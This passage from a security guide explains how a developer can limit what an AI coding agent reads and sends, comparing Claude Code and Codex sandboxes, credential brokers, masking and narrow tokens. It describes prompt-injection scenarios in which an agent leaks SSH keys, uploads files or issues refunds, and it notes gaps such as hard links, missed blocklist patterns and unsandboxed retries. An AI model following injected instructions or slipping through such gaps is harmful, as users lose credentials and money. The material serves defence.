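The first option is easy to misconfigure because a dot in `allowRead` means the project folder in the project's settings file, but `~/.claude` in the user's own settings. If Ana puts the dot in her user settings, commands can't read her project, which she will soon notice. But they can now read `~/.claude`, which contains transcripts of earlier sessions, and she won't get an error about that.

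The software company makandra seems to have published this mistake. Its *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* gives an example for readers' user settings that blocks the home folder. The list of reopened folders in its *Updated* starts with a dot. The example may have worked as intended in the version makandra used, but anyone copying it now should replace the dot with the project's full path.

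### Vermont's guidance on overlapping rules

The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. It recommends deny rules set by the organisation for paths that Claude should never touch.

The guidance's rule for overlapping sandbox settings is less reliable. In the guidance, updated on 31 August 2026, `allowRead` overrides `denyRead`, but in Anthropic's October documentation, the rule with the narrower path applies. The two rules give the same result in the first case below but not in the second.

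| Sandbox settings | Under Vermont's rule | Under Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deny `~`, allow `~/shop` | The project is readable | The project is readable |
| Allow `~/shop`, deny `~/shop/.env` | `.env` is readable | `.env` stays blocked |

Anthropic's settings reference from late November supports the newer account. According to the reference, paths that `denyRead` blocks by exact path or wildcard stay blocked inside a broader `allowRead`. Before version 2.1.236 on macOS, a broader `allowRead` reopened paths that a wildcard had blocked, so Vermont's rule may describe older behaviour. A team with old installations should update them before relying on a pattern such as `~/**/.env`.

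A developer can widen the sandbox by adding a narrower `allowRead` entry that reopens part of a folder the organisation blocked. Administrators can prevent this by accepting `allowRead` entries only from the organisation's managed settings.

### Codex and Crewroom

Codex runs local tasks in a sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Sandboxing*. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* describe two Codex settings, one for what the agent can access and another for when it must ask for approval. A new installation lets commands write in the workspace and requires approval to go further.

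Codex's ordinary modes still let commands read most of the disk. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes newer permission profiles, in beta in July 2026, that can limit reading too. One example profile denies access to the whole disk, then allows access to the workspace and the few system folders that common tools need. If the user writes a profile but leaves its list of files empty, Codex keeps access restricted and shows a warning.

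| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| What commands can read by default | Almost the whole computer | Most of the disk |
| How to limit reading to the project | A setting, or a pair of sandbox rules | A permission profile (beta) |
| Network access for commands in the sandbox | New sites need approval | Off until the user enables it |
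| What the sandbox leaves out | File and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers | MCP servers, app connectors, browser control |
| What happens if the system cannot enforce the limits | Commands run without a sandbox by default | Codex refuses the command |

The last row gives the strongest argument for Codex's design. A user who believes the sandbox is on may take more risks, so running without it is worse than stopping.

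A profile can still contain a blocklist. OpenAI's example makes the workspace writable but denies `**/*.env`, a pattern that misses `.env.local`. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, down to a depth the user chooses. Codex could miss a file below that depth or one that a command creates later.

Crewroom, Joshi's own harness, is stricter than Claude Code about letting commands run outside the sandbox. When a user permanently allows a command to run there, the permission covers only the exact text of that command. In Claude Code, a rule that allows every `curl` command also lets Claude retry a blocked one outside the sandbox without asking the user. But Crewroom's stricter rule cannot protect a file that the agent can read from inside the sandbox.

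Joshi also argues that a harness should keep its sandbox on even in its most permissive mode. The other harnesses he tested with such a mode turned the sandbox off in it, so one click could give an injected instruction all of the user's access.

### The same seven requests

Ana now limits the agent's reading to `/home/ana/shop`. The agent requests the same seven paths with its file-reading tool, in auto mode.

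| Requested path | Two deny rules | Project folder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shop/.env` | Refused | Opened | Refused |
| `/home/ana/shop/config/prod.yaml` | Opened | Opened | Opened |
| `/home/ana/shop/logs/debug.log` | Opened | Opened | Opened |
| `/home/ana/.env` | Opened | Refused | Refused |
| `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| `/home/ana/.aws/credentials` | Opened | Refused | Refused |
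| `/home/ana/shop/deploy-key`, a link to the SSH key | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| **Secrets blocked** | **3 of 7** | **4 of 7** | **5 of 7** |

The folder limit blocks only one more secret than the deny rules, but Ana did not have to remember any of them. It would also block a login that a new tool saved outside `shop` next month. As with the deny rules, reading through the symbolic link fails, but reading through a hard link to the SSH key would still work.

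The deny rules are still useful because the folder limit alone leaves `.env` readable. With both in place, the agent can read only two of the seven secrets, the live database password in `prod.yaml` and the payment token in `debug.log`. These are among the most valuable secrets in the project, so blocking the other five protects Ana less than the count suggests.

The best way to protect `prod.yaml` is to give the agent access to fewer files. Ana does not need the live password to develop the shop on her laptop, so she can move the file to a deployment folder outside `shop`, where the folder limit would block access to it without another rule. If the agent is only changing the shop's page designs, she could start it in the folder that holds them, which would also keep it from reaching the log.

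### Network limits as a second barrier

As long as the agent can read the live password, limiting the agent's network access makes the password harder to steal. Saltzer and Schroeder called this confinement, meaning that a borrowed program can use some data but cannot release it. Limiting network access does not keep the password from the model or its provider.

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each site against a list of allowed ones. The list starts empty, and in Manual mode Claude Code prompts the user when a command needs a new site. In auto mode, Claude names the sites each command needs, and a classifier reviews them along with the command. Approval lasts only for that command.

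The proxy normally checks the site's name but not the encrypted contents, so it may not stop an upload to an approved site such as `github.com`. Anthropic also warns that code in the sandbox might disguise its destination and reach an unapproved site.

Claude Code's WebFetch tool runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's list of allowed sites does not limit it, and Ana needs separate permission rules for it. In the mode that skips permission prompts, even sandboxed commands can reach sites outside the list unless she has made the list strict.

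Codex is safer by default because it keeps the network off. But if a user enables network access in a permission profile without adding rules for particular sites, commands can reach any public site. A user who needs only one package registry can avoid this by allowing only that registry.

Network limits can also protect credentials that are not stored in files. On a cloud server, programs can often request temporary login credentials from a special local address. Claude Code's proxy blocks connections to an allowed domain if it resolves only to such an address, and Codex has a similar guard. This prevents an attacker from reaching the credential service just by pointing an allowed domain at it.

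Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out SSH keys, while one with unrestricted file access could change the system to gain network access.

### What the limits cost

A sandbox can break ordinary work, such as running Ana's tests. The tests connect to a test database on her laptop, but most database software does not use the sandbox's proxy. On Linux, a command in the sandbox also cannot connect directly to a database outside it, so the tests fail even if she lets them read the password.

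She could use `excludedCommands` to run the tests outside the sandbox, but the tests would then have all of her access, and the agent can edit them. If a prompt injection got the agent to add code that reads `~/.aws/credentials` to a test, the sandbox would not block the read. On Linux, the test command could more safely start its own temporary database, because a command in the sandbox can reach servers it started itself. Running both the agent and the database in a container would also work, but would take longer to set up.

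Other common tools have similar problems. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does Git over SSH on macOS. Anthropic suggests switching Git to HTTPS or, if the user has to keep SSH, excluding from the sandbox only the Git commands that use the network.

makandra's example excludes every `git` command, so all of them can run with the user's full access. It also opens every Unix socket, a kind of local connection between programs, which would include Docker's if Docker is running. It does turn off retries outside the sandbox, but these exceptions weaken its block on the home folder. Some exceptions are harder to avoid. makandra also reopens `~/.rbenv` and `~/.nvm`, which hold programming-language tools that its developers need.

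An exception should therefore allow only what the failed tool needs. If a tool cannot write its cache, allowing writes to that one folder is better than excluding the tool from the sandbox. If it needs another site, Ana can add that site to the list. She should also review her old allow rules, since a rule she wrote to avoid prompts can let a failed command run again outside the sandbox. Strict sandbox mode prevents these retries.

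The benefit users will notice most is fewer prompts, which reduces approval fatigue, the tendency to accept requests without reading them. Saltzer and Schroeder said protection should be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. Claude Code can run commands in the sandbox without asking, because the operating system limits what those commands can do. Until version 2.1.324, it did this by default whenever the sandbox was on, but users now have to choose it.

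Ana should limit which files the model can read before she turns off the approval prompts, because a prompt may be her only chance to stop a command from opening a secret file that isn't on the blocklist.

UT Austin's slides include the instructor's own settings, with a warning that students should not start with them. The settings block about twenty kinds of accident, such as deleting the whole disk, and allow every other shell command without a prompt. The instructor relies on saving all important work elsewhere and reviewing every change, which can help recover a deleted file but can't undo the leak of a password.

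## Can an agent use a credential it cannot read?

Ana's folder limit and deny rules still let the agent read her live database password and her payment token. She could also block the two files that contain them, but then the programs the agent runs in the sandbox could not read those files either, and some programs need a credential to work. A credential broker avoids this conflict. It is a separate program that holds the credential and adds it to outgoing requests, so the agent can use the credential without reading it.

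*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 142 studies and found that most defences for AI coding tools rely on the model's judgement. A credential broker doesn't. It uses the password on the model's behalf and keeps it out of the model's context, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it.

### How a broker works

Suppose Ana's shop charges customers through a payment company's website, and the agent has to run the shop to test a change.

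1. Ana gives the payment token to the broker and names the site that may receive it.
2. The shop gets a placeholder, a random text in the place where it expects the token.
3. The shop sends its request with the placeholder in it.
4. The request goes through the broker, which runs outside the sandbox and checks the destination.
5. If Ana approved that site for this token, the broker replaces the placeholder with the token and sends the request on.
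6. The payment company answers, and the broker passes the answer back to the shop.

If a prompt injection makes the agent send the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker gets a text that the payment company won't accept.

Cloudflare (2026) and Deno offer this for code in their cloud sandboxes, and Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a version for sandboxes on a user's own computer. Docker keeps the real values in the operating system's password store or fetches them from a password manager. On a Linux computer without a password store, it falls back to a file protected only by file permissions.

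A broker must limit where in a request it replaces the placeholder with the real credential. If it did so everywhere, an agent could write the placeholder in a public comment on an approved site, and the broker would publish the credential. For user-defined secrets, Docker replaces the placeholder only in chosen headers, the lines of a request that carry logins and other technical details.

The credential can also come back in the response, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker masks these credentials in responses, including some encoded forms, but warns that it can't catch every form.

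### Masking in Claude Code

Claude Code's version is called masking. Commands in its sandbox see a placeholder that lasts for one session, and the sandbox's proxy inserts the real value. Masking has three conditions:

- The proxy must see inside encrypted requests. It normally sees only the name of the site, so Ana has to turn on `network.tlsTerminate`, which lets the proxy decrypt each request before forwarding it. Anthropic still called this setting experimental in late November 2026. Without it, the placeholder reaches the site unchanged and the login fails, but nothing leaks.
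- The destination must be on the sandbox's list of allowed sites. Ana should also name the sites for each credential in `injectHosts`. If she leaves that out, the proxy inserts the credential in requests to every allowed site.
- The masking rules must come from Ana's own settings, her organisation's or the command line. Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's settings, since a stranger's project could otherwise have her credentials sent to its own site.

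Claude Code can mask environment variables on every system where its sandbox runs, but it can mask files only on Linux and WSL2, where commands read a copy with a placeholder in place of the credential. On macOS, it blocks the file instead, so a tool that logs in with that file stops working.

If a file contains ordinary settings as well as a token, Ana can write an extraction pattern that marks the secret part. If the pattern matches nothing, perhaps because an update changed the file's format, Claude Code by default skips the masking rule, and commands can read the real file. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` makes the file unreadable in that case, which is safer for any file that might contain a live credential.

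Masking applies only to commands run in the sandbox, so Claude Code's file-reading tool can still open the real file. A Read deny rule would stop that, but Claude Code also adds the paths in such rules to the sandbox's blocked paths, so commands probably couldn't read the masked copy either. Ana can avoid this conflict by masking an environment variable and keeping the value out of the project's files. Hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox and could still receive the real value.

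Masking also works only for credentials that are sent through the proxy. Most database drivers ignore the proxy, so Ana can't use masking for her live database password. Claude Code can mask just the password inside a database address, which lets programs read the rest of the address, but they still can't connect to the database.

Each request to Amazon's cloud carries a signature calculated from the secret key, so the proxy has to sign the request again with the real key. It can't do this for some kinds of request, such as streaming uploads.

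On macOS, some tools that would benefit from masking, including GitHub's command-line tool, may reject encrypted connections inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running those tools outside the sandbox, but they then have the user's full access and their real stored logins.

### A test of one vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. Code in a sandbox names a service, and the vault adds the login to requests for that service's site.

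The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a GitHub login and one with a key for FRED, an economic data service. They made 16 checks in total and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. Some checks searched for the credential in environment variables, common credential files and the program's own requests. Others contacted three sites that return whatever they receive, as well as unrelated services that should not get the login.

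All 16 checks gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the program sending it had no credential. This shows that the sandbox had network access, without which it would have leaked nothing anyway. None of the three sites sent back a login, and OpenAI's service responded that it had received none.

The request to FRED failed because the vault was misconfigured and put the key in the wrong part of the request. The researchers counted this as a configuration fault rather than a security failure. That seems fair, but it makes the clean results from the FRED experiment weaker evidence, because no successful request showed that the vault was using the key.

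The study did not compare the vault with another design, and it did not test prompt injections, redirects, a compromised destination or repeated attempts. The search for leaked credentials relied partly on recognisable formats, so it could have missed one in an unusual format. The results show that the separation worked in one configuration, but not how often it would fail under attack.

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

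| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential goes to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Hidden instructions in material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| Credential allows more than the task needs | 20 | 15 |

The last row barely changes because hiding a credential doesn't reduce what it allows.

### Misusing a credential without reading it

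An agent that uses a credential through a broker can still be a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. If Ana's payment token can issue refunds, a prompt injection could make the agent refund every order, even though the token never leaves the broker. If the agent has a brokered login to a customer database, it could copy the customers' records into its context.

Hiding an SSH key doesn't by itself limit its use. By default, Docker forwards the user's SSH agent (a program that holds keys, not an AI agent) into the sandbox. Programs in the sandbox can have it sign logins but can't copy the key. An injected instruction could therefore make the AI agent log in to any server that accepts the key and that the sandbox's network rules allow.

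*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker that limits what an agent can do with a credential it cannot read. The broker logs in to a named server itself, rather than forwarding the SSH agent, and runs only commands of an approved form. For web requests, it checks the site, the page, the type of action and the structure of the data. A rule could allow new payments but not refunds, if the payment company handles them at different addresses.

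CapSeal also rejects requests that already contain a credential. This should help against attacks like the one on Claude Cowork, which used the attacker's key to upload files to an approved site. A broker that only replaces placeholders would let that request through, because it contains no placeholder.

*SUDP* (2026) sets a stricter goal, which is to let the agent trigger an operation the user authorised without gaining "reusable authority", the ability to trigger more than one. A placeholder that works for a whole session arguably doesn't meet this goal. Approving every request separately would be tedious for routine work but makes sense for a bank transfer.

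### Narrow and short-lived tokens

A broker's rules protect a service only from requests that pass through the broker. If the token itself has narrow permissions, the service rejects any request made with it that exceeds them, whoever sends the request.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured how much narrow tokens help. Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, in which an agent reads hidden instructions while doing an ordinary task. He ran five small models ten times on each scenario, recorded the request each model made next, and replayed that same request with a broad token and with three kinds of narrow token. Because the request stayed the same, a difference in the result could not come from the model choosing differently.

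With the broad token, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model. With the narrow tokens, it carried out no harmful requests and did not refuse any request that the task permitted. The models followed the hidden instructions just as often with the narrow tokens as with the broad one.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because of how the study defines harm:

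H = C × Y

A narrow token that works stops the service from carrying out any request outside the task's permissions. If harm is measured by counting the requests outside those permissions that the service carries out, the count is always zero. A zero confirms that the checks worked, but it leaves out harm that an attacker could do within the permissions, such as sending a misleading email from an agent that is allowed to send email.

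Hagverdiyev also wrote the permissions for each task himself. In practice, someone has to work out what a task needs before the agent starts, which is harder for "fix the checkout page" than for "summarise this file".

One answer is to issue a token only when the agent requests a particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent then needs another credential to request that token. It recommends that this first credential only identify the requesting program, so that stealing it doesn't give access to every service. A separate check of the user, the rules and the requested action then determines whether the agent gets the token.

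Such tokens can also expire quickly. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes an Amazon cloud credential that can only add rules to one firewall group and expires after 900 seconds, the shortest time Amazon's service supports. An automated attack could do damage in those 15 minutes, but the credential would be useless by the next day. Most of the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack still worked the day after they were stolen.

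### Keys in secure hardware

*Agent Authenticator* proposes combining narrow permissions with keys that malware can't copy. The design builds on passkeys, which let people log in to websites with a key stored on their phone or computer. A security chip would hold a separate key for each service the agent uses, and would sign logins without releasing the key.

Ana would sign a mandate listing which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, and when its permission expires. At each login, the harness, not the model, would supply the site's address, so a prompt injection couldn't get a login for a fake site. The service would then issue a short-lived token that works only with the key. If the mandate marks an action as risky, Ana would have to approve that exact action, possibly on another device.

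The author had not built a full version by November 2026 and reports no measurements. According to the paper, the design would have blocked the credential theft in the Nx attack. This is plausible, because the malware collected stored tokens and the design leaves none on disk. However, the chip can't identify which program requested a signature. Ordinary software has to do that check, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat it. The design also doesn't prevent misuse of a service that the mandate permits.

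Human approval is a last check on such misuse. Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring it for actions such as transfers, deletion and publication. But people often approve dangerous requests, and *Agent Authenticator* leaves open whether they would read its approval requests carefully. Ana should therefore require approval for only a few actions and use narrow permissions for everything else.

### Ana's two remaining secrets

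| Measure | Live database password in `prod.yaml` | Payment token in `debug.log` |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the secret out of `shop` | The folder limit blocks it | The old copy in the log remains |
| Masking | Doesn't work with most database drivers | New runs in the sandbox log only a placeholder |
| Short-lived credential | A stolen copy soon stops working | The logged copy soon stops working |
| Narrow permissions | A read-only login can't change orders | A restricted token can't issue refunds |

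Moving `prod.yaml` out of the project is still the simplest way to protect the database password, as long as Ana leaves the folder limit on and keeps the password out of any settings that the agent's commands inherit.

Masking suits the payment token better, because the shop sends it in web requests. Ana should put a new token in a masked environment variable and allow it only for the payment company's site. If the company offers a test token that moves no real money, she should use that, so that even a successful prompt injection can't refund a customer. She still needs to remove the line that prints the token, because the shop would log the real value whenever she ran it outside the sandbox.

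### What to do after an exposure

If the agent has already read `prod.yaml`, Ana should replace the password before she deletes anything, because every other copy of the password, including any that an attacker has, will still work after the file is gone. Earlier research that Kenney and colleagues cite found that many secrets in public GitHub repositories still worked long after being committed.

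1. Create a new password, store it where the agent can't read it, switch the live shop to it and cancel the old one. If there are signs of theft, Ana should cancel the old password immediately, even if the shop goes offline for a few minutes.
2. End any sessions that someone opened with the old password, and cancel any tokens issued through it. These may keep working after the password changes. An intruder may also have created a new account or key, so Ana should look for ones she doesn't recognise.
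3. Replace every other secret in the same file or output, because the agent probably read all of it.
4. Check the database's access records from the time of the exposure onwards. A new password can't undo the theft of customers' data, and Ana may have to inform them.
5. Remove the copies from logs, transcripts, memory files, backups and the repository's history, without asking the agent to search for them.

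Some secrets cannot be canceled. If the agent exposes the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before a thief takes it.

Removing the copies is still worthwhile after the old password stops working. The same transcripts may contain customers' names and addresses, which Ana can't replace. The old password can also help an attacker guess the new one if she changed only a digit.
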